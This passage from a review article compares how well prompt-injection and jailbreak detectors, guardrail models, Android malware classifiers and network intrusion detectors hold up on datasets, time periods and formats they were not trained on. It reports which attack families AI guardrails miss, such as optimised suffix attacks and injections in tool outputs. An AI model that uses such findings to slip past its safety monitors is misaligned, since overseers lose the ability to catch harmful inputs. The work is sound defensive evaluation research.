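| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
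| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of prompts, and Deepset's official test set has only 116, so the smallest gaps between the columns are imprecise. These gaps also mean different things, because the probe did well on SafeGuard and was mediocre on Deepset, whether or not it had trained on the dataset being tested.

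Detection rates also varied within a single type of attack. When Fomin left out each dataset in turn, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 42.8% of those in HarmBench. On InjecAgent, where the attacks arrive in a tool's output, it caught 98.9%, while the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none. Using a larger model did not solve the problem, as probes on Llama-3.3-70B caught 29% or 65% of the same attacks, depending on the layer. Reading the 8B model's activations a few tokens later raised detection on HarmBench from 43% to 65% but lowered it on LLMail, a set of email injections, from 71% to 29%.

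All these accuracies use a fixed threshold of 0.5, but the best threshold varied widely between left-out datasets. A developer with labelled examples could therefore recover some of the lost accuracy by finding a better threshold. The pooled AUC also depends mainly on how scores differ between datasets. Still, poor separation within datasets is part of the problem. For one version of the Llama probe, the average AUC within the mixed datasets was only 0.867 under LODO.

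### What the probes relied on

Fomin suspected that the probes were using dataset identity as a shortcut and tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each token's activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. Researchers hope that each feature represents a single concept, which would make the probe's weights easier to interpret. For the Llama model, the list had 131,072 features, with about 47 active at a time.

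A classifier trained on these features identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time. The original activations gave 89.1%. (Recognisable sources can also be useful: *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) studies how to notice that prompts are coming from a source of attacks absent from the training data.)

That result shows that the probes could have used dataset identity, but not that they did. Fomin therefore measured how much each feature's weight depended on any one dataset. Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is left out. The feature's retention is

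rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

where the minimum is over all the datasets. Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.8 in the full probe, between 0.7 and 0.9 when most datasets are left out, and 0.2 when Mosscap is left out. Its retention is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A negative ratio means that the feature pointed to the opposite class once that dataset was gone.

Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) for Gemma-3-27B. The share depended heavily on the cut-off, ranging from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama features were active at least one and a half times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so they would have looked like good signs of an attack. One of them kept only 3% of its weight when Jayavibhav was left out.

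A feature with low retention can still be a valid sign of an attack. Six of the 14 flagged features depended on Mosscap, which supplies nearly all the password-extraction attacks in the collection. A feature that responds to requests for a secret password would lose most of its weight without Mosscap, even though such a request is a good reason to flag a prompt. The 28% is therefore better read as the share of important features that depend on one dataset than as the share that would fail elsewhere.

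Fomin also removed all 14 flagged features. This changed the pooled AUC by just 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap. Fomin's explanation is that the remaining features carry similar information. If one feature responds to email headers and another to email signatures, a probe that loses the first can still recognise emails by the second. Alternatively, the flagged features may have been doing little harm. Removing 14 features out of 131,072 can't show which explanation is right.

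In a broader intervention, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the original activations that best distinguished the datasets, so that the probe could not use them. If these directions had carried only dataset identity, LODO accuracy should have held steady or improved. It fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions lowered it by about 0.02. Accuracy on individual datasets changed much more, rising by 21.4 points on LLMail and falling by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Fomin concludes that the information that identifies datasets partly overlaps with the information that identifies attacks.

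Some of that overlap probably comes from how the collection was built. When several datasets are entirely malicious and several entirely harmless, a direction that separates attacks from harmless prompts also helps to tell those datasets apart, so removing everything that identifies a dataset also removes some of what a detector needs.

Removing these directions was one of seven standard fixes that Fomin tried. The others were training against a classifier that guesses the dataset, three ways of reweighting the training data, balancing the classes, and deleting the flagged features on Gemma. They changed LODO accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, far too little to close the gap. Training against a dataset classifier gained 0.4 points overall, with a gain of 13 on one dataset and a loss of 9 on another. Fomin did not tune the methods exhaustively, so better settings may exist.

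### Guardrail models and new prompts

Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, and this matters most where the study compares its probe with other developers' products. At thresholds that gave similar false positive rates (3.7% for the probe and 3.0% for LlamaGuard, Meta's guardrail model), the probe caught 59.5% of jailbreaks and 53.1% of indirect injections, while LlamaGuard caught 28.9% and 27.4%. For direct requests for harmful content, LlamaGuard caught 97.4% and the probe 64.7%. Meta trained LlamaGuard to recognise such content, so the comparison partly measures what each detector was built to flag. The drop under LODO is easier to trust because it reflects badly on the kind of detector the study builds, and because Fomin has released the code.

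Two dedicated injection detectors failed in opposite ways on the same data. ProtectAI's detector flagged only 8% of indirect injections and 4.2% of harmless prompts. Deepset's detector flagged more than 99.9% of the injections, but also 82.4% of the harmless prompts.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found a much larger ranking reversal when it tested ten guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B scored 56.2% and 49.7%.

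Those figures need some checking because about 93% of the new prompts are labelled harmful, compared with 62% of the public ones. A guardrail that rarely flags anything will therefore lose accuracy on the new set even if it handles each kind of prompt as well as before. Young's totals for each class allow a rough estimate of the share of harmful prompts each model caught in each set. The ranges allow for a model classifying anywhere from none to all of the ten harmless new prompts correctly.

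| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Nearly all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop on the new prompts comes from the change in proportions. Qwen3Guard does get worse by this measure, and its ranking relative to Granite-Guardian does reverse. The 16-point difference between them on the new prompts is larger than chance would usually produce with 145 prompts.

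The study's team wrote the new prompts, and Young acknowledges that this may favour the styles of attack they expected to succeed. The annotators agreed closely on the labels (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but a guardrail built around a narrower definition of harm could reasonably label some prompts differently from all of them. Young suggests that some models may have been trained on the public test prompts, but says that this can't be proved. An unfamiliar style of attack would also lower the scores on the new prompts. As with the mail filters discussed earlier, testing the models on newly written prompts in the style of the public datasets would help to separate the two explanations.

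Young recommends judging guardrails by how well they generalise, and suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B or LlamaGuard-3-1B may be better choices than Qwen3Guard where new attacks are likely. But Granite-Guardian's accuracy gap between public and new prompts was small, at 6.5 points, largely because it did poorly on the public prompts too. LlamaGuard-3-1B had the highest accuracy Young reports on the new prompts, at 51.0%, while a guardrail that flagged every prompt would have scored 93%.

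### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, trained two detectors on each of four datasets and tested them on the other three, giving twelve train-test pairs. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak contain single prompts, BeaverTails contains questions with answers, and TomGibbs contains attacks disguised with word-substitution ciphers.

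Both detectors start with a network that turns a text into a list of numbers. Qiu and Li fine-tuned it on the training source so that harmful texts were close together and far from harmless ones. One detector then classifies the numbers with logistic regression. The other groups the training examples into clusters and gives a new text the label, harmful or harmless, of the nearest cluster centre, or prototype.

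| Test | Logistic regression | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset, mean of 4 | 91.9% | 89.9% |
| Another dataset, mean of 12 | 70.3% | 71.9% |
| Another dataset, without 2 directions that share prompts | 66.1% | 68.0% |

Logistic regression was more accurate than prototypes on all four datasets when the training and test data came from the same one, but prototypes were more accurate on average after a change of dataset, and in eight of the twelve pairings of training and test dataset. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak have some prompts in common, so when a detector was trained on one and tested on the other, a few of the test prompts had already appeared in the development data. Both detectors scored above 90% in those two pairings and below 80% in the other ten.

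The advantage of prototypes comes almost entirely from one training source. When Qiu and Li trained on TomGibbs, by far the smallest dataset, prototypes scored 5.7 points higher on average, compared with 0.2 points higher in the other nine directions. The logistic regression trained on TomGibbs flagged between 72% and 91% of the harmless inputs in the other datasets, while prototypes flagged 35% to 42%. Yet the two methods had nearly equal mean AUCs in these three directions, at 0.672 and 0.678. Most of the difference therefore came from how well the threshold carried over, and a new threshold would probably remove much of it.

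Fomin found the opposite with a simpler detector of this type, which measures the distance to a single centre for each class and does not fine-tune the network. It scored 76.0% under LODO, against 81.8% for logistic regression. Together, the two studies give little reason to expect prototypes to generally work better on new data.

Some of the drop between datasets also comes from different labelling rules. In BeaverTails, the label depends on the answer as well as the question, so the same question can be labelled safe with one answer and unsafe with another. A detector trained on WildJailbreak has only learned to judge prompts. The logistic regression trained on that dataset scored 58.3% on BeaverTails, where flagging everything would have scored 55.4%.

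Detectors can transfer fairly well between datasets that are more alike. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained ARBITER, a guardrail that writes arguments for and against a prompt being safe before classifying it. The version trained on AEGIS2.0, a safety dataset from Nvidia, had an F1 of 0.842 on WildGuardMix, 0.049 below the version trained on WildGuardMix. On ToxicChat, a dataset of real users' prompts, it scored 0.718, 0.105 below the version trained on ToxicChat.

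In the same experiments, LEG-large, a lighter guardrail also trained on AEGIS2.0, scored slightly higher than ARBITER on that dataset (0.875 against 0.872) but lower on WildGuardMix (0.790 against 0.842). ARBITER's score on AEGIS2.0 varied by about 0.003 between random seeds, so the two were effectively tied there. The reasoning step did not always help. Among versions trained on WildGuardMix, one that answered without reasoning scored lower than ARBITER on WildGuardMix (0.880 against 0.889) but higher on ToxicChat (0.719 against 0.688).

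In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared a wider range of detectors, from logistic regression on word frequencies to fine-tuned language models. They trained the detectors on a mixture of three public datasets and tested them on three outside collections. The best detector changed from one test to another. Fine-tuned models did best on the familiar data and on a collection that combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions. The word-frequency model was unexpectedly competitive on a harder collection, whose harmless prompts contain words typical of attacks.

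### New formats and strict thresholds

A guardrail may also receive a familiar kind of harm in an unfamiliar format, such as the log of an AI agent's actions. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) found that a change of format could matter more than a change of dataset. Qwen3Guard-0.6B, a small guardrail trained on prompts and responses, had an F1 of 0.85 on WildGuardMix's test prompts but 0.10 on ATBench, a collection of agent logs. PolicyGuard-4B, built to check whether agents follow a given policy, scored 0.88 on a benchmark for that task but 0.07 on ATBench.

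Pham and colleagues then trained the small guardrail further on 1,000 safety cases, each written in several formats, including agent logs. Its F1 rose to 0.66 on ATBench and increased by an average of 0.45 across three benchmarks with new formats or policies, while its scores on ordinary prompts and responses barely changed. The improvement is large, but 0.66 is not a good score, because flagging every log would give about 0.67 if half of them were unsafe. The training data are also synthetic, and Pham and colleagues do not claim that the guardrail can handle entirely new kinds of harm.

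A detector with a high AUC on new attacks may still catch very few of them at a false positive rate that a busy service could accept. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors based on a model's internal computations against twelve families of jailbreak, using four language models. They set the thresholds on real users' harmless prompts. At a target false positive rate of 1%, no detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the families, although the highest average AUC was 0.962.

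The ranking also depended on the measure. On Llama-3, a method called MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmless and malicious examples, had a higher average AUC than a linear probe (0.962 against 0.938). At the 1% target, however, the probe caught 41.6% of attacks and MTK only 17.4%. Thresholds set on a cleaner dataset of written instructions missed their targets on real traffic. For MTK, the actual rate was between 11.6% and 27.2% when the target was 5%. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes another evaluator that uses LODO to test whether a single threshold works across datasets.

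Adding examples of a missed attack to a detector's data can make it worse at catching other attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues tried this with SAA, a family of attacks that appends an optimised string of characters to a request. With a 5% target, the detector MTK caught 0.2% of SAA prompts on Llama-3. Replacing a quarter of its malicious reference examples with ones resembling SAA raised this to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. Anyone who adds a new dataset to a detector like this should therefore retest it on the old attacks.

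### Detectors that transferred well

Some detectors have lost almost no performance on new data. In *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026), a linear probe trained on JailbreakBench, a small collection of harmful and harmless requests, caught all 520 requests in AdvBench and 398 of the 400 in HarmBench, with an AUC of 1.000 on both. Fomin's Llama probe, by contrast, missed more than half of HarmBench even though its training data included AdvBench.

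The two probes differ in their language models, training data and thresholds, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. One likely reason for their different results is that the first had a narrower task. Most requests in JailbreakBench and AdvBench name a harmful act directly, with verbs such as "make" and "create". Fomin's probe had to use a single boundary to detect these requests, hidden instructions in emails and attempts to extract passwords. The paper's own, more complex detector missed slightly more requests than the probe, three in AdvBench and five in HarmBench. Three of those five were about copyright, and their wording was less like the training data.

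*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports even better results for AdvGuard, which detects attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. When each of four attack families was left out of training in turn, AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of the attacks with no false positives. But only the attacks were new. The harmless prompts in the training and test sets came from the same pool, so a detector could do well by learning to recognise that pool and flagging everything else. Such a detector might raise many false alarms on another company's traffic.

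*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) includes a test that changes the text surrounding the injected instructions. Its detector, DeFuse, looks for injected instructions that stay inactive until a trigger occurs. DeFuse was trained with Enron emails as its only harmless text, and it had an AUC of at least 0.9996 on several other collections when every document was cut to 100 words. It had learned much more than the style of Enron's mail, but for documents of varying length, the threshold had to take length into account.

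## How do malware and intrusion detectors fare in later years and on other networks?

Malware detectors have to work on software from later years as well as from other datasets. Attackers keep releasing new programs and the operating systems they target keep changing, so a detector trained on one year's software may be unfamiliar with the next year's. Splitting the data at random hides this problem because the training and test sets then contain software from the same years. Malware also comes in families of closely related programs, and a detector trained on one member of a family can often recognise the others.

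Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much this inflates the scores of Android malware detectors, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the work to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018 in a journal version, also called *TESSERACT*. In the time-ordered tests, they trained detectors on 2014 apps and tested them on apps from the next four years.

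### Rules for a realistic test

Both versions of *TESSERACT* set the same three rules for the test data:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. The malicious and harmless apps in each test period must date from the same period. Otherwise a detector can separate them by age, for example by whether an app uses a recently added Android function.
3. The share of malware must be close to the share in real use. Estimates for Android ranged from 6% to 19%, and both versions settled on 10%.

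Developers can still choose any share of malware for the training data, because the choice affects the detector and not the fairness of the test.

Kan and colleagues compared two detectors that use the same features, such as the permissions an app requests. Drebin is a linear classifier and DeepDrebin is a neural network. The table shows their F1 scores when the training and test data contain the same share of malware. The last column gives the score of a detector that flags every app.

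| Share of malware | Split | Drebin | DeepDrebin | Flagging every app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Random, ten folds | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| 10% | Time order | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 90% | Random, ten folds | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 90% | Time order | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Every score is lower when the detectors are trained on earlier apps and tested on later ones than when the apps are split into random folds. Which detector does better depends on the share of malware. Drebin leads at 10% malware. At 90%, the two tie under random folds, but DeepDrebin leads when the data is split by time. That lead means little because both detectors do worse than simply flagging every app as malware.

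Drebin's lead at 10% is also doubtful. Over the four test years, Drebin missed 13,251 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 3,201 harmless ones, while DeepDrebin missed 13,180 and wrongly flagged 4,711. With roughly 20,500 malicious apps in the test data, these counts give F1 scores of about 0.47 and 0.45. The 0.36 in the table may come from a different training run.

Taking the malicious and harmless apps from different periods can raise or lower a classifier's score. In the 2018 version, Drebin scored 0.77 with apps chosen this way and 0.58 when the test followed all the rules. In the journal version, the corresponding scores were 0.30 and 0.47. The direction of the change probably depends on whether signs of an app's age indicate the same class in the test data as in the training data.

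### One score for a whole period

A detector's score usually changes from month to month, so Pendlebury and colleagues introduced a summary called area under time (AUT). If f(k) is the score in month k and there are N months,

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2

where the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. Suppose a detector has F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 over four months. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.45, so the AUT is 1.85/3, or about 0.62. A detector with a steady F1 of 0.62 would have the same AUT. A company that retrains every two months should prefer the first detector, which has an AUT of 0.8 over its first two months.

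Pendlebury and colleagues found that the neural network performed best over two years, with an AUT of 0.64, against 0.58 for Drebin and 0.32 for MaMaDroid, a detector based on how an app's functions call one another. MaMaDroid would have seemed the best choice from the published scores, because its developers reported an F1 of up to 0.99, on data that was 86% malware.

With two more years of data, Kan and colleagues concluded that the neural network's advantage was inconsistent. The table shows the AUT of F1 for each year after training, with no model updates.

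| Test year | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| All four | 0.50 | 0.49 |

DeepDrebin leads only in 2016. A study that ended that year would naturally favour it.

Most of the early decline came from missed malware. Over the first two years, Drebin's average precision was 0.85 but its recall was only 0.49. Much of the new malware no longer resembled the old, though harmless apps were still recognisable as harmless.

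Detectors for other kinds of file performed more steadily. A detector for Windows programs had an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months, and one for PDF files had 0.97 over ten weeks. Both figures are imperfect measures of ageing. The Windows detector's score fell in early 2018, but the dataset's creators had deliberately chosen more elusive malware for that year. Ten weeks may be too short for PDF malware to change much.

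### Keeping a detector up to date

Kan and colleagues also tested several ways to slow the decline. They tried retraining every month on all the apps seen so far. They also tried active learning, in which people label only the apps with the least certain predictions and developers add those to the training data, and rejection, which sets uncertain predictions aside for people to check. The table shows the AUT of F1 over four years, with 10% malware in the original training data.

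| Strategy | Apps to label or check | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 0.496 | 0.489 |
| Active learning, 1% a month | 1,993 | 0.632 | 0.651 |
| Active learning, 5% | 10,052 | 0.698 | 0.713 |
| Active learning, 10% | 20,127 | 0.705 | 0.753 |
| Active learning, 25% | 50,355 | 0.763 | 0.793 |
| Full monthly retraining | 201,490 | 0.794 | 0.819 |
| Rejection | 29,391 (Drebin), 35,127 (DeepDrebin) | 0.537 | 0.613 |

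Labelling 1% of apps, or about 42 a month, gave nearly half the benefit of labelling them all. Retraining on all of them would require about 138 labels a day. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 a day by hand, which would be enough for labelling 25% of the apps.

The gains might be smaller in practice. The labels come from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, and its verdicts take about a year to settle. The experiment used settled verdicts from the start, but a company retraining on recent files would have to rely on early verdicts, which are more often wrong.

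Rejection compared poorly with active learning over four years. For Drebin, it required more checks than 10% active learning and gave a much lower score. Rejection worked better at first, especially after Kan and colleagues adjusted the share of malware in the training data. With that change, DeepDrebin with rejection had an AUT of 0.804 over the first two years, slightly above the 0.791 it reached with 25% active learning. Over all four years, it scored 0.635 with rejection and 0.801 with active learning.

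Raising the share of malware in Drebin's training data from 10% to 55% did little on its own, increasing Drebin's AUT by only 0.009. The number of malicious apps it missed fell from 13,251 to 10,409, but its false alarms nearly quadrupled, from 3,201 to 12,053.

Which detector performs better also depends on the updates and the time horizon. With active learning, DeepDrebin outperformed Drebin at every labelling rate over four years, but Drebin did better at every rate over the first two. Both are older designs tested on apps from 2014 to 2018, so the results are better evidence about how to test a detector than about how fast a current one will degrade.

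### How common are these mistakes?

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, looked for ten common mistakes in 30 papers from leading security conferences. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped to settle disagreements. Four of the mistakes bear directly on performance in new settings:

- **Sampling bias**, where the data do not represent what the detector will face, was at least partly present in 90% of the papers.
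- **Data snooping**, where developers use information they would not have in practice, such as data from the future, was at least partly present in 73%.
- **Testing only in a laboratory setting** was at least partly present in more than half.
- **Reliance on shortcuts** was clearly present in 20%. This may be an underestimate, because many papers did not examine what their models had learned.

Every paper had at least three of the ten mistakes. The reviewers chose the papers as examples of work on a range of security problems, so the percentages are not estimates for the whole field. They also gave authors the benefit of the doubt when a paper was unclear.

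Arp and colleagues then showed how one of these mistakes arises in Android data. About 80% of the apps in AndroZoo, the collection that *TESSERACT* also uses, come from Google Play. But among apps that at least ten antivirus products flag, about 70% come from Chinese app markets. Sampling harmless and malicious apps without regard to origin therefore produces two classes that come largely from different markets.

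To measure the effect, they paired 10,000 harmless Google Play apps with 1,000 malicious apps, either from Chinese markets or from Google Play. They trained and tested detectors on each combination separately. Drebin's recall was 96.4% with the Chinese malware and 84.6% with the Google Play malware, while its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. A detector based on sequences of program instructions had a recall of 88.3% with the Chinese malware and 73.4% with the Google Play malware.

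Malware on Google Play may be harder to detect because it had to get into an official store, which could explain part of that difference. But the address play.google.com was among the five features that most strongly indicated a harmless app, which is good evidence that the classifier learned a shortcut. Training on the Chinese malware and testing on the Google Play malware would show how much the shortcut reduces detection.

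*TESSERACT* counts an app as harmless if no antivirus product flags it and as malicious if at least four do. It leaves out the apps in between, which make up about 9% of AndroZoo. Arp and colleagues warn against removing uncertain cases from test data, because a detector in use can't skip them. Even the time-ordered scores may therefore be too high.

### Why network datasets differ

Intrusion detectors look for attacks in network traffic. Some classify single packets, while others classify flows, which summarise a connection with details such as its duration and the number of bytes sent. Real traffic is private and hard to label, so researchers often build a small test network and attack it themselves.

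*ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 83 datasets for industrial control systems, which run equipment such as power plants and factory lines. Only 15.7% of the datasets came from real operations. Most (85.5%) concentrate on the late stage of an attack, when the attacker disrupts the equipment, and only 8.4% follow an attack from the office network through to the equipment. A detector could therefore do well on most of these datasets without having to detect an intruder's first steps.

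Staged attacks can also be too easy to spot. Arp and colleagues examined a recording of Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices, on a network with three PCs and nine such devices. All normal traffic seemed to stop when the attack began. A rule that only counted packets in a ten-second window caught 99.6% of malicious packets at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Kitsune, a detector made of several neural networks, caught 88.2%. Packet counting is still not a good defence against Mirai, since a real infection would probably be a tiny part of a network's traffic.

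Datasets are also recorded with different tools. One may describe packets and another flows, so researchers who use both must discard every feature the two don't share. Port numbers are among the few features most datasets have in common. A port number indicates which service on a machine a message is for, such as its web server. If the people who staged an attack always aimed it at the same port, a detector can learn to recognise the port instead of the attack.

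### Detectors on another network

For years, researchers have found large drops in performance when intrusion detectors are tested on networks other than those they were trained on. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (Hakim, Uddin and Anich, 2026) summarises several earlier studies. Cantone and colleagues trained four classifiers on one company-network dataset and tested them on three others. Near-perfect scores fell to chance level, which they attributed to anomalies in particular datasets. Verkerken and colleagues found a substantial average drop for unsupervised detectors, which learn without attack labels. Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti built XeNIDS, a framework for testing detectors across several datasets. They found that such tests can reveal hidden risks and that combining datasets can extend the range of attacks a detector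 covers without new labelling.

Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, tested three simple classifiers on UNSW-NB15, a general network dataset, and TON_IoT, which covers internet-connected devices. When they trained and tested on random splits of the same dataset, a random forest was the most accurate, with 95.1% on UNSW-NB15 and 99.8% on TON_IoT. When they trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, its accuracy fell to 39.5% on UNSW-NB15 and 38.1% on TON_IoT.

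The table shows why logistic regression's accuracy of 77.8% on TON_IoT is misleading, though it appears to be the best result in that test. The false positive rates are calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy that the study reports.

| Trained on UNSW-NB15, tested on TON_IoT | Accuracy | Attacks caught | Benign traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 38.1% | 38% | 62% |
| Logistic regression | 77.8% | 99.8% | about 100% |
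| Naive Bayes | 25.9% | 5% | 2% |

About 78% of the TON_IoT records are attacks, and logistic regression flagged almost everything. Naive Bayes had the lowest accuracy, but it was the only one of the three classifiers that flagged a larger share of attacks than of benign traffic.

The comparison between datasets used only the seven features they shared, while the tests within each dataset used all of its features. Some of the drop may come from losing features rather than changing networks. A random split with the same seven features would have separated the two causes. But losing features would normally push a classifier towards guessing, and the random forest did worse than guessing. Either some features had the opposite meaning on the new network, or the two datasets encoded them differently. Hossain and colleagues replaced categories such as protocol names with numbers, but do not say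 whether each name got the same number in both datasets.

Hakim, Uddin and Anich trained four small models on Edge-IIoTset, a dataset from an industrial test network, and ran them unchanged on two other datasets. Gotham 2025 contains packets from 104 devices, and WUSTL-IIoT-2021 contains flows from an industrial control testbed. All four models had F1 scores of about 0.97 on the training network. When attacks made up a realistic share of the traffic, the models scored 0.18 to 0.28 on Gotham and 0.09 to 0.13 on WUSTL. Flagging everything as an attack would have scored about 0.19 on Gotham and 0.14 on WUSTL.

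The next table breaks these scores down, again with false positive rates worked out from the reported figures.

| Model | Gotham: attacks caught | Gotham: benign flagged | WUSTL: attacks caught | WUSTL: benign flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 57% | 56% | 98% | 99% |
| Feed-forward network | 58% | 36% | 74% | 99% |
| Convolutional network | 46% | 39% | 73% | 98% |
| Recurrent network | 61% | 34% | 67% | 99% |

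The decision tree did no better than chance on Gotham, and on WUSTL every model raised alarms on benign traffic more often than on attacks. WUSTL does not record TCP flags, the markers that open and close a connection, so the researchers set those four features to zero. This may have contributed to the failure, because the models had learned from data in which the flags were informative.

The four models scored within 0.001 of each other on the training network, so those scores could not have shown which model would do best elsewhere. The recurrent network had the highest F1 on Gotham and the lowest on WUSTL, and the reverse was true of the decision tree. The ranking was unstable even on a single network. On one sample of Gotham traffic, the convolutional network scored 0.194 in the main experiment but averaged 0.277 over five training runs with different random seeds, with a standard deviation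 of 0.106. D'Amour and colleagues described this problem as underspecification.

The study also claims that testing on balanced classes can change which network looks harder. The models scored higher on WUSTL than on Gotham in the samples it calls balanced, but lower in the realistic ones. However, the reported precision, recall and accuracy imply that the "balanced" samples were about 37% attacks for WUSTL and 10% for Gotham. F1 rises with the share of attacks, so this difference is enough to explain why the ranking changed. Recall hardly differed between the two kinds of sample.

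### Port numbers as a shortcut

Engelen and colleagues showed that a classifier could do well on a popular benchmark using only the destination port. To prevent this, Hakim, Uddin and Anich later replaced each port number with one of four categories: no port, below 1024, 1024 to 49151, and above 49151. In early experiments with exact port numbers, the decision tree and the recurrent network clearly beat the other two models on the training network. That advantage disappeared with the categories, so it apparently came from the exact port numbers.

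The models still used ports as a shortcut after port numbers were grouped into categories. According to SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions, the five most important features in both the decision tree and the feed-forward network were port categories. These accounted for 83% of the total importance in the tree and 73% in the network. The tree relied most on a missing destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of attack traffic in the training data but only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL.

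This explains missed attacks better than false alarms. If a sign of attack becomes rare, a detector should flag less traffic, yet on WUSTL the models flagged nearly everything. Other features, or the absence of port patterns that had marked traffic as benign, must have contributed to the false alarms.

Removing ports entirely does not solve the problem either. Hakim, Uddin and Anich describe a 2026 study by Bilal and colleagues that excluded all ports and network addresses. Its models still lost up to 30 points of class-averaged F1 when trained on one industrial dataset and tested on another.

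### Adapting with labelled examples

A company that installs a detector could label some of its own traffic. To see how much this helps, Hakim, Uddin and Anich split a sample of Gotham traffic in half, updated the models with part of one half and tested them on the other half.

- The decision tree's F1 did not improve until it had 14,805 labelled examples, when it rose from 0.170 to 0.638.
- The recurrent network reached 0.585 with 2,961 examples, but fell to 0.429 with 14,805.
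- The feed-forward network rose only from 0.264 to 0.289, and the convolutional network did not improve at all.

The researchers conclude that the ability to adapt depends on the type of model. Their experiment can't establish this, because they retrained the tree on the old and new data together but briefly fine-tuned the neural networks on the new data alone, with a low learning rate. The networks might have done better with more training. Training a tree on only the 14,805 Gotham examples would show whether the old data helped.

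Doing well on Gotham did not make a model resistant to deliberate attacks. When an automated method altered 100 inputs from the computer network used for training to fool each model, the accuracy of the recurrent neural network, the best model on Gotham, fell to 6%. The decision tree, the worst on Gotham, kept about half its accuracy.

### A malware classifier that transferred

In *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis*, Deshagouni, Akther and colleagues (2026) report much better results on new data for a different task, identifying the family a malicious program belongs to. They turn each program into a greyscale picture, with one pixel per byte, and train a network to give pictures from the same family similar lists of numbers. They then assign each new program to the family of its closest match in a gallery of labelled examples.

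A network trained on one collection of malware images, MalNet-Images-Tiny, identified the right family for 88.5% of programs in another, MalImg, without retraining. Training on MalImg itself gave 94%. A harder test used 17 families absent from the training data, with programs from another source converted to images in a different way. The network was right 73.1% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

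Part of this success comes from the gallery, which must contain labelled examples of the new families even though the network stays fixed. Members of a family are often close variants, which makes the nearest match easier to find. The researchers checked that no test picture appeared in the training data, but a test program could still have a near-copy in the gallery.

The task also has no harmless class, so the study does not test whether the model can separate malware from all the legitimate software a company might run, as a detector must. Its results suggest that a learned measure of similarity can carry over to new sources when given fresh examples for comparison. An analyst could use such a measure to sort known malware.

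### Telling a cross-source test from retraining

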